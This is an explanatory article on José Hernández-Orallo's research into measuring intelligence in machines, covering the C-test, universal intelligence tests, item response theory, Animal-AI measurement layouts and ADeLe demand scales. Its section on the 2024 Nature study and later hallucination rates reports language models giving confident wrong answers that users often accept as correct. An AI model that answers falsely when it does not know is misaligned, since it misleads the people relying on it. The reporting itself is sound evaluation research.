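# José Hernández-Orallo's career and research on measuring AI capabilities

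## Intelligence tests derived from computation, 1996–2012

José Hernández-Orallo is a Spanish computer scientist who studies how to measure intelligence, mainly in machines but also in people and other animals. He is Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and a professor, on partial leave, at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), where he began this work in the second half of the 1990s. He earned his computer science degrees at UPV and then, according to the author's note to a paper by Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, a doctorate in logic and philosophy of science at the University of Valencia. His early work draws on both subjects. He looked for questions whose difficulty anyone could calculate before a person or a machine had tried to answer them, while other AI researchers mostly tested their systems on particular tasks,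 such as chess or translation.

In the best-known test of machine intelligence, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, a judge converses by text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that the test measures humanity rather than intelligence, gives no score, takes a long time to yield a reliable verdict and needs a human judge. (David Dowe, of Monash University in Australia, became Hernández-Orallo's main collaborator in these years.) A contest at Dartmouth College in January 2000 illustrates the lack of a score. Akman and Blackburn (2000), in *Alan Turing and Artificial Intelligence*, report that the judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes, and that none of the six competing programs passed for a human. A program named Alice won, but the result does not show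 how far ahead of the runner-up it was, or provide a way to compare it with the winner of another year.

### Difficulty as the length of a program

The replacement came from algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information an object contains by its Kolmogorov complexity, written K. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A long string of alternating ones and zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A long record of coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself.

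Unfortunately no general procedure can compute K. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and some of those run for ever. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, avoids the trouble by charging for running time as well as for length:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that produce x of [length(p) + log₂ time(p)]

Time is counted in steps of the reference machine, not seconds, so a faster chip does not make an object simpler. If a 20-bit program produces an object in 1,024 steps, or 2 to the power of 10, and no other program for that object has a lower sum, the object's Kt is 20 + 10, or 30. A 24-bit program that finished in 16 steps would lower it to 24 + 4, or 28.

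The sum indicates how much work it may take to find the program from its output alone. Levin also described a search that runs all candidate programs side by side, giving shorter ones a larger share of the time. As Hernández-Orallo (2026) explains in *Artificiality's First Exam*, this search succeeds within 2^length × time steps. For the 20-bit program, that is 2^20 × 2^10 = 2^30, or about a billion steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is again 30. Each further bit of Kt therefore doubles the effort the search may need. This is an upper limit, and a solver who already has a good idea of what kind of pattern to expect can finish far sooner. The gap between the limit and the actual effort later caused the first serious trouble for the research programme.

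### The C-test

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado built the C-test on this quantity, and in 2000 he presented it to a wider readership in the article *Beyond the Turing Test*. They defined intelligence as the ability to comprehend, and comprehension (the "C" in the name) as finding a pattern that accounts for every symbol in the evidence, without exceptions. The test's items look like those of an ordinary IQ test. The examinee sees the start of a series of letters and has to supply the next one.

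The difference is that each series is the output of a program in a minimal language, the instruction set of a very simple processor. The difficulty of a series is the Kt of the best program that an exhaustive enumeration finds for it. For example, the series a, d, g, j has difficulty 9 and continues with m, since each letter is three places after the previous one. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has difficulty 12. It alternates between two series, one going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other going forwards in steps of two (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

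Any finite series can be continued in endless ways, each justified by some rule. The C-test deals with this by requiring unquestionability, which means that no rival program of similar length may continue the series differently. Hernández-Orallo gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails. One rule writes the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, so the next letter is c. Another rule writes a once and every later letter twice, so the next letter is d. The two rules are about equally short, so the series is excluded. Adding a sixth letter can fix such an item, because only one of the two rules would still fit. The requirement also makes the results depend less on the choice of reference machine, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe claim only to have reduced this dependence and the ambiguity, not to have eliminated them.

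For the score, Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives this formula:

score = sum over difficulties h of [h^e × share of the series at difficulty h that the examinee answers correctly]

Testers explicitly set how much weight hard items get by choosing the exponent e. When e is 0, all difficulty levels count equally, and when e is 1, success at level 14 counts twice as much as success at level 7.

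Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave the test to people, using difficulties from 7 to 14. Items below 7 looked trivial, and the two researchers themselves struggled with items above 14. The same people also took a conventional IQ test. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) call the correlation between the two results strong, but they give no coefficient or sample size, describe the procedure as amateur, and admit that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. It is hard to conclude much from that. Hernández-Orallo also reports a relation between human success and calculated difficulty from the same preliminary trial, which is more interesting because the difficulties were calculated without using anyone's performance.

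### A student program that passes

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote that the research plan "was hit by a fatal torpedo". The problem was a program that Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote to take IQ tests. It was a third-year undergraduate project of about 960 lines of Perl, with a list of 25,143 words. Given a series of numbers, it tried arithmetic progressions, geometric progressions, squares, cubes, Fibonacci sequences and a few hybrids until one fitted. It beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It could also solve difficult C-test items and, overall, score slightly better than people.

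The program's good score did not contradict the mathematics, because Kt limits the work of a searcher that starts with no knowledge of the likely patterns, and the student had put those patterns in by hand. But the score was not evidence of general ability. People who are good at completing series tend to be good at many other mental tasks, which is why psychologists put such items in IQ tests. The Perl program could do little besides series and word fragments.

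Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that IQ tests work for people because they rely on many things that nearly all people share, whereas someone testing an unknown machine can take nothing for granted. They also concluded that difficulty has to come from the item itself. Psychologists usually call an item hard when few people in some reference population solve it, but machines form no such population, and a programmer can easily write a program that fails the easy items and passes the hard ones. This argument about difficulty is a fairly good defence of the C-test's method, but it does not show that the C-test measures general intelligence. In 2000, Hernández-Orallo had not claimed that it did. In Akman and Blackburn's summary, passing was only a necessary condition for comprehension.

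Other critics doubted that intelligence is all about finding patterns. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reported the usual reply, that finding patterns also takes memory to store and match observations, and deduction to check a hypothesis against them. But they accepted that an examinee who only looks at a series and answers doesn't need to plan or explore. Hernández-Orallo had already suggested an interactive version with rewards and penalties in 2000.

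### From series to environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter got there first with a full definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they wanted a concept that no particular set of senses, goals or hardware would limit, and they took their setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, observes what happens and collects numerical rewards. An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results in every computable environment:

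Υ(π) = sum over environments μ of [2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)]

Here π is the agent, V is its expected total reward in environment μ, which is at most 1, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Nobody can administer this test as it stands, because it requires infinitely many environments, infinitely many actions in each, and a quantity that no computer can calculate. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe show that using a finite sample would not be enough, because the weights also cause problems. The roughly sixteen environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95 per cent of the total weight, so a highly intelligent agent that did poorly on trivial tasks would get a low score. High complexity also does not guarantee difficulty. An environment's one demanding region may be reachable only by a particular sequence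 of n two-way choices, and the environment seems simple to any agent that does not reach it. An agent choosing at random would get there on average once in 2^n attempts.

Their own test therefore admits only discriminative environments, meaning those that can tell agents apart. An environment that always gives the same reward, or gives rewards at random, produces much the same result for all agents and wastes test time. Formally, every point must offer at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a fixed number of steps. An agent can still make a mistake it can never undo, but its later actions must continue to affect its reward. Draughts fails this condition because some positions lose whatever the player does. It could be repaired by scoring a loss after 45 moves above a loss after 25.

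Environments also have to be balanced, meaning that rewards run from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random has an expected reward of zero. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, explain that when all rewards are positive, a rising total may reflect either good behaviour or just more time in the environment. In one example from the 2010 paper, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. Pressing at random still gets it a banana once in three tries on average, so its total grows for as long as the session lasts. If each wrong press took away half a banana, random pressing would bring in nothing on average, and any score above zero would mean that the animal had learned something about the rule.

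The last change, which gives the "anytime" test its name, lets testers stop whenever they like and still have an estimate, which improves with the time available. To make good use of a short session, the test replaces Legg and Hutter's fixed weights with a distribution that adapts towards the complexity that suits the examinee. Computerised exams that choose each question based on earlier answers do something similar, but their difficulty ratings come from previous candidates' results. A universal test has no such record, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate the complexity of each environment beforehand, using a version of Kt that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program. Slow environments therefore count as complex, and the test does not get stuck waiting for them.

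### People against Q-learning

The Anytime Universal Intelligence (anYnt) project aimed to turn this theory into a test that people and machines could take. It ran from September 2009 to December 2011 on a Spanish government grant. The project page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, lists five team members from UPV, Monash and the Universidad Complutense.

The prototype test, Λone, puts the examinee in a small world of cells linked by arrows that show the possible moves. Two other figures, Good and Evil, move through the same cells under the same kind of program. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones, and this symmetry keeps the world balanced. The designers avoided a flat grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction that would have given them an advantage.

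In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the test to Q-learning and to 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Q-learning is a standard, fairly simple reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. There were 20 tests, each taken by one person and by Q-learning. Each test had seven exercises, ranging from 3 cells and 20 steps to 9 cells and 80 steps. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and had to discover which symbol was Good.

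| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

Q-learning scored slightly higher than the people, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). With only 20 people, this does not prove that the two are equal. Still, a sound test of general intelligence should have put university researchers well ahead of an algorithm that uses a lookup table, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say that the results do not represent the real difference in intelligence.

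The team offered several explanations. They had tuned Q-learning beforehand by trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments. The exercises were unrelated, so people could not apply what they had learned in one to another. Good and Evil repeated a fixed cycle of moves and never reacted to the examinee. Λone also left out the adaptive part of the 2010 theory, so the experiment tested only a simplified relative of the anytime test. But the team mainly suspected the universal distribution, which favours small environments with simple patterns and leaves hardly any room for rich interaction. They next proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution as a more realistic source of environments.

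A companion experiment, reported in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011), had better results. It compared Q-learning over 10,000 steps with three reference agents: a random agent, a follower that stepped towards Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and an "oracle" that could foresee Good's next move. In a sample eight-cell world, the random agent averaged 0, the follower close to 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. Over hundreds of environments, Q-learning's rewards fell clearly as complexity rose, so the calculated complexity did predict how well one learning system would perform.

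Complexity hardly affected the other three agents' performance, which was a problem for using it to measure difficulty. The follower's strategy can be described in one sentence and works about as well in a complex environment as in a simple one. By 2015 Hernández-Orallo had identified the cause. In a letter series, the pattern is both the task and the solution, so one number describes the complexity of both. In an interactive environment the two can differ, and a very simple policy may do well in a very complex environment. He concluded that difficulty should depend on the complexity of the solution.

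### The choice of machine

One objection to everything built on Kolmogorov complexity (K) is that K is uncomputable. The reply was to use Kt, which is computable but can take a great deal of computation, so the anYnt experiments used a cruder substitute, the length of a description after ordinary file compression. In the comparison with people, a 26-digit movement pattern had a compressed length of 19. The correlations with complexity in those experiments therefore depend on a rough approximation.

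The other objection is that K depends on the reference machine, because a pattern that takes a short program on one computer may take a long one on another. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines shifts K by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for long programs, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives nearly all the weight to the shortest programs, where the constant can decide the outcome. Hernández-Orallo conceded in 2015 that a suitable choice of machine could turn their formula into virtually any measure of performance. The C-test is less affected because it weights each level of difficulty separately and excludes series with close rival explanations. Its difficulty figures still depend on one minimal processor with no knowledge of the world, a limitation he returned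 to in 2026 with a successor that uses language models as the reference machine.

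## From scoring tasks to measuring abilities, 2012–2024

In the anYnt experiments, Q-learning, an algorithm that relied on a lookup table, did about as well as university researchers. In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo did not take this as evidence against tests for all kinds of examinee. The prototype had worked as a shared test, since people and Q-learning had taken exactly the same exercises, but it had not measured intelligence properly.

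The two researchers proposed a wider field called universal psychometrics. Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. The universal version would measure any cognitive ability in any kind of subject, whether a person, an animal, a machine, a swarm, or a person working with a computer. Their approach no longer required a single test for every subject.

When testers do want a shared test, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo separate the task, which must be identical for everyone, from the interface, which testers adapt to the examinee. Λone, for example, could show its cells as a string of characters or as coloured squares. A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. One of their examples is Kate Allatt, who once had locked-in syndrome. People around her assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking.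 A test that required speech would have scored her zero whatever her abilities.

Scores may not be comparable even when the interface is fair. People usually do much better with the coloured squares than with the characters, although both contain the same information and converting one into the other takes little work. A tester who finds a good interface for people and a poor one for an octopus will underestimate the octopus's abilities.

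Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also wanted testers to define an ability first, as a set of tasks with a scoring system, and to look for interfaces afterwards. In most existing tests, the ability ends up being whatever the test measures. They compared this practice to building early thermometers without knowing exactly what temperature was. The comparison partly supports the usual practice, since those thermometers were useful and helped physicists define temperature.

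### Performance and ability

Hernández-Orallo applied this thinking to his own field in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016), a long survey that grew out of a 2014 summer school lecture. He called the usual practice of scoring systems on chosen tasks "task-oriented" evaluation, and wanted researchers to measure abilities instead. A task score measures performance, which depends on the particular items as much as on the system. An ability is a property of the system and should predict its results on items that nobody has tried yet. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (Cambridge University Press, January 2017) makes the case at length.

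Suppose a program gets 80 out of 100 addition problems right. If the 20 failures are the problems with the longest numbers, a tester can tell roughly how long a sum the program can handle, and can predict that it will fail most new long sums. If the failures are a mix of short and long sums, the tester can't make that prediction from the same 80 per cent score.

Hernández-Orallo made the same objection to BIG-bench, a benchmark he had helped to write. It contains more than 200 tasks for language models, and the title of the paper that introduced it refers to quantifying their capabilities. On his web page, he comments that "we do not measure capabilities (only performance) there despite the title".

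Task scores also go out of date. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), Hernández-Orallo describes a cycle of "challenge-solve-and-replace", in which researchers drop a benchmark once AI matches human performance on it and replace it with a harder one on which people still do better. Each new benchmark has its own scale, so old and new scores are hard to compare.

The 2017 book still relies on algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length on which the C-test was based. Its seventh chapter, *Intelligence and Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017), uses the theory to generate exercises much like those in IQ tests and to explain what they measure. Hernández-Orallo tells readers they will need it from then on. But most AI benchmarks consist of items such as photographs or questions in English, for which the shortest program is hard to calculate.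 For these, he and his colleagues used a statistical method that estimates an item's difficulty from a population's results, a practice he and Dowe had criticised among psychologists.

### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers from the same table of results. Psychologists had long used it for exams and questionnaires. In *Item Response Theory in AI* (2019), Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues applied it to classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. The classifiers are the test-takers and the examples are the items. In a common form of the theory, the probability that a system gets an item right is:

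P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is the item's discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones), and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success.

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. For a system with an ability of 1.5, the exponent is −2 × (1.5 − 1) = −1, and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. For a system with an ability of 0, the probability is only 0.12. If the item's discrimination were 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.38, and the result would be much weaker evidence of which system was better.

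*NASirt* (2020) describes a version with an extra parameter for guessing, which is useful for multiple-choice questions because even a very weak system will sometimes pick the right answer. It also says that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues interpret a classifier's ability as the level of difficulty at which it can solve problems, which is closer to Hernández-Orallo's idea of an ability than an average score is. *Data vs classifiers, who wins?* (2021) describes related experiments, one with 128 classifiers from 11 families of algorithms and another with AI players on two collections of video games. The video game study added an indicator of generality, which is how consistently a player succeeds on everything up to a given difficulty.

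The weakness of the method is that difficulty depends on which systems took the test. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* that adding new items can change the parameters of an old item, and adding new systems can change the estimated ability of an old system. Testers often set the average ability to 0. If a new generation of models then raises the average by one point, an item's difficulty drops from 1 to 0 and a system's ability from 1.5 to 0.5, although neither the item nor the system has changed. The gap between them still gives the same prediction, but anyone comparing the published figures from the two years will be misled. Testers can link the scales by keeping some old items and systems in each new round, but they have to keep doing this because the systems being tested change every few months.

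A new item also has no results from which to estimate its difficulty. In 2022 Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and two others published a paper on predicting difficulty. Prediction helps with new items, but a prediction of how hard a population would find an item still depends on the population.

### A second base in Cambridge

Hernández-Orallo spent the academic year 2017–18 on sabbatical in Cambridge, as a visiting fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and at Clare Hall, a Cambridge college. He then became an Associate Fellow of CFI and, from Valencia, continued to work with its researchers. He is now CFI's Director of Research, a Research Professor at Cambridge, and an Associate Fellow of the university's Centre for Human-Inspired AI. He also belongs to the Valencian Research Institute for AI (VRAIN), part of UPV. According to his University of Cambridge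 profile, *Professor José Hernández-Orallo*, he co-leads the CAPAIBLE Lab in CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme.

His main collaborators in Valencia include Martínez-Plumed, on item response theory, and Cèsar Ferri. Ferri and Hernández-Orallo worked on measures of classifier performance and later on machine teaching, which looks for the examples that teach a learner a concept most efficiently. In Cambridge he worked with the psychologist Lucy Cheke on tests modelled on animal research and with John Burden on inferring abilities from results. Hernández-Orallo, Burden, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others wrote a 2022 paper on how useful and safe a general-purpose language model is when people write their own prompts. He has been building a benchmark of data science tasks for AI agents with Cheke and Lorenzo Pacchiardi.

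### Animal-AI and measurement layouts

Psychologists who study animals can't ask their subjects what they understand, and often have only a few subjects, so they vary the task to rule out other explanations for what the animal does. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and colleagues brought this approach to AI with the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition they ran in 2019. Entrants trained programs to move around a simulated 3D arena and collect rewards among obstacles and dangers. The organisers showed entrants an arena with all the objects that might appear, then tested the programs on tasks adapted from experiments with animals and young children.

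An average score on such tasks does not show why an agent failed. If a reward rolls behind a wall and the agent doesn't fetch it, the agent may lack object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight), have a poor memory, or be bad at getting round walls. If it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely explanation. Burden and colleagues turned this reasoning into a statistical method called the measurement layout, a network of equations that connects the features of each item to an agent's abilities and to its chance of success.

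They first tried it on 69 simple tasks from the competition and 68 of the entrants. This layout has two abilities, navigation (from 0 to 5.3) and vision (from 0 to 1.9), in the same units as the distance and size of the rewards. One entrant, Juohmaru, succeeded on 54 per cent of the tasks. The team estimated its navigation at 2.50, its vision at 0.92 and its noise level at 0.26. Noise covers successes and failures that the tasks' features don't explain.

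For example, an item might place the reward 2 units away, directly behind Juohmaru, with a size demand of 0.5 (smaller rewards have higher demands). The function σ below is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

1. A reward directly behind the agent counts as one and a half times as far away, so the navigation demand is 2 × 1.5 = 3.
2. The navigation part is σ(2.50 − 3) = 0.38.
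3. The vision part is σ(0.92 − 0.5) = 0.60.
4. The agent needs to see the reward and also to reach it, so the layout multiplies the two parts: 0.38 × 0.60 = 0.23.
5. Noise of 0.26 means that this result gets a weight of 0.74. The other 0.26 goes to a constant, 1 minus the agent's average success, which is 0.46. The predicted chance of success is 0.74 × 0.23 + 0.26 × 0.46 = 0.29.

With the same reward in front of the agent, the chance rises to 0.40. For rewards to the left or right, the layout also accounts for any bias towards one side. An entrant named Thursday had a rightward bias of 1.14, which the layout adds to Thursday's navigation margin when the reward is on the right and subtracts when it is on the left.

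To estimate an agent's abilities, the researchers work backwards from its results. They start by treating every level of ability as equally likely, then use a computer to find which levels best explain the agent's successes and failures, given the features of each item. A single failure on the item above could be due to poor navigation or poor vision, but if the agent also collects small rewards nearby, poor navigation is the more likely cause. Each agent's estimate uses only its own results, so adding a stronger agent does not change the others' scores, whereas in item response theory it could.

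The method requires each agent to take many varied items. Even with 69 items, the estimate of Juohmaru's navigation ability was uncertain, at 2.50 ± 1.08. To check the predictions, the team repeatedly held back a fifth of the tasks and estimated the abilities from the rest. For agents with success rates between 20 and 70 per cent, the layout predicted the missing results better than the agent's average did. It was less useful for the very best agents, whose results hardly varied. The published formula also fits these agents poorly. It gives an agent at the top of the navigation scale a probability of only σ(0) = 0.5 of reaching the most distant reward, yet the best entrants succeeded on 99 per cent of the tasks.

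Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition entrants, so the researchers also tested the method on 30 imaginary agents with known abilities. One team made up the agents' results on a set of object permanence tasks, and another tried to work out what each agent could do. The second team described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly. It was very good at finding the specific weakness of agents that had object permanence. It failed to spot the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the layout did not include the type of task. The method can therefore find only the causes that its designers thought of, and Burden and colleagues acknowledge that designing a layout takes detailed knowledge of the domain.

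Nobody can do this kind of analysis when developers publish only averages. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Ryan Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues urged researchers to break results down by the features of the test items and to release the result for each one.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

The group's best-known study of language models is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, which *Nature* published in September 2024. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, including Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and Hernández-Orallo, compared smaller and larger models, all now long out of date, from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. Some of the models had extra training to follow instructions. The test items were additions, anagrams, questions about places, science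 questions and exercises in transforming information. The researchers used people's judgements to place the items on a scale of difficulty for humans, and classed each response as correct, wrong or avoidant, meaning that it declined or sidestepped the question.

The larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers, but the gains were mainly on difficult items. All models tended to do worse on items that people found harder. Even so, there was no range of easy items where the models could be trusted to make no mistakes, or where users could be sure of catching them.

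The models also avoided fewer questions. OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* reports that, among responses that were not correct, a growing share were wrong answers rather than avoided questions. This share was above 60 per cent in several of the refined models. People who checked the answers accepted roughly 10 to 40 per cent of the wrong ones as correct.

This share can rise while the number of wrong answers falls. Suppose an old model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and avoids 40. Wrong answers are a third of its 60 failures. A new model answers 80 correctly, answers 15 wrongly and avoids 5, so wrong answers are three quarters of its 20 failures. Its users see fewer wrong answers, but when it fails to answer correctly, it is much more likely than the old model to give a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. "Less reliable"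 in the paper's title fairly describes that change, though many readers probably took it to mean that the newer models made more mistakes.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected outside experts' reactions to the *Nature* paper. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the Open University of Catalonia, praised the study but thought that few people use language models for anagrams or addition. His colleague Josep Curto noted that the human participants were not experts in the subjects. The most serious criticism was that the study was dated, since the journal had received it in June 2023 and it did not cover OpenAI's o1, a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering. Pablo Haya, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, tried an early version of o1 on the paper's example prompts and saw a significant improvement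 where GPT-4 had failed.

Zhou and colleagues replied with a document listing several dozen failures by newer models, including o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1. They described these examples as anecdotal. The examples show that the problems still occurred, but not how often, so they don't refute Haya's point that the problems had become less common.

More systematic evidence on guessing comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. The company defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which is nearly the same measure that Zhou and colleagues used. In September 2026 it reported a rate of 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra (Artificial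 Analysis, 2026).

The company's figures from late October and November differ widely between leading models:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figure is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three are from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The September figures are not directly comparable with the November one because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in Intelligence Index v5. According to its announcement of that version (2026), it removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and added new ones.

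A model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often. In November GPT-6.2 Astra answered a larger share of these questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guessed on more than half of the rest. A low guessing rate also does not show how much knowledge a model has. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gives the lowest rate, 1 per cent, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined 99 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly.

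The trend that Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 therefore does not always hold. Google's rates show that a developer can build a very capable model that usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates show that many capable models still guess. These rates are averages over factual questions, so they do not show whether models still make mistakes on items that people find easy.

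## Difficulty scales for current AI systems, 2025–2026

Most published results for AI models, including guessing rates, have the two weaknesses of task scores. Benchmarks saturate as models approach full marks, and a score on one benchmark poorly predicts results on other tasks. Hernández-Orallo notes that several versions of ARC, a series of abstract reasoning puzzles, have saturated, and that its makers had to redesign it each time.

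Hernández-Orallo has worked on two ways to measure the difficulty of test items for AI systems. ADeLe, short for "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels", rates how much of each ability an item requires, whichever benchmark it comes from. C-test ONE, a successor to the 1998 C-test, generates new items and calculates their difficulty before any strong model has been tested on them.

### Rating what an item demands

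A large team from Cambridge, UPV, Microsoft Research Asia, Princeton and elsewhere developed ADeLe. The first author, Lexin Zhou, also led the 2024 study of wrong answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues described the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in its final version in *Nature* in 2026.

The method starts with 18 rubrics, each describing demand levels from 0 to "5 or above" with three example items per level. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability: atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online) and volume (how long a competent person would need). A nineteenth measure,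 unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will fail, so a question with four options scores 75.

The levels are roughly logarithmic. An item is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would have a more than 95 per cent chance of including someone who gets it right, and at level 5 if that would take a group of 100,000. In practice, the raters compare each item with the example items. A February 2026 proposal would calibrate the scales on the world population. By the same rule, a group of all 8 billion people would correspond to almost level 10.

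The team applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. This required 289,944 ratings, far too many for people to make, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For example, GPT-4o rated a medical question about a 58-year-old man 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, and 4 for knowledge of natural sciences. It rated the question 3 each for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, and 0 each for spatial reasoning and modelling other minds.

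To measure a model's abilities, the researchers run it on all the items and plot its success rate against the demand level, with one curve per rubric. An item counts towards a curve only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand on that rubric. The medical question therefore counts at level 5 of the applied sciences curve but not at level 4 of the natural sciences curve, because a model that knew the science might still fail for lack of medical knowledge. The model's ability on each rubric is the level at which the fitted curve passes 50 per cent success. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, the ability for natural sciences was 4.3, based on the 3,785 items that remained. The 18 abilities make up the model's ability profile.

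Zhou and colleagues show why this measure differs from an average. Llama's success rate on those 3,785 items is 62 per cent, but adding 500 copies of each level-5 item would lower it to below 40 per cent without changing the curve or the ability of 4.3. The calculation also uses no other model's results, which avoids the shifting scales of item response theory.

### Predicting success on new items

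The simplest prediction method compares each ability with the matching demand, using the S-shaped function from the measurement layouts. For Llama and the medical question, a natural sciences ability of 4.3 and a demand of 4 give 1 / (1 + e^(−(4.3 − 4))) = 0.57. A generalised mean then combines the results for all 18 abilities with the unguessability score. A random forest, a collection of decision trees, predicts better. The team trained a forest for each of 15 models to predict from an item's 19 ratings whether that model would succeed.

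They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Information given to the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings by GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
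| All 19 ratings by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One general difficulty rating, 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The team also trained predictors on each item's text, using either word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) or a fine-tuned Llama model. On familiar tasks, the best of these separated successes from failures about as well as the demand ratings did, but their predicted probabilities were less accurate. Zhou and colleagues report that the demand ratings predicted results substantially better on new tasks and benchmarks.

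The full set of ratings has a smaller advantage over a single difficulty rating. Asking GPT-4o "how difficult is this?" gives an AUROC of 0.699 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.747 for the full set. The larger gain is in calibration, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities match actual success rates. On new benchmarks, the average gap is 3.8 percentage points with the full ratings and 9 with the single one. Calibration matters when deciding whether a model is reliable enough for a job. Prediction was also weaker for OpenAI's o1, the most capable model in the study. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.673 for o1, compared with 0.802 for GPT-4o.

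### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The ratings can describe a benchmark as well as a model. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks lack items at some levels of the ability they are meant to test, or require other abilities as well. TempReason and TruthQuest each target a single domain, but their highest demands are often in other domains. TimeQA, Date Arithmetic and several others make low demands of every kind. Most of the 20 benchmarks require little spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

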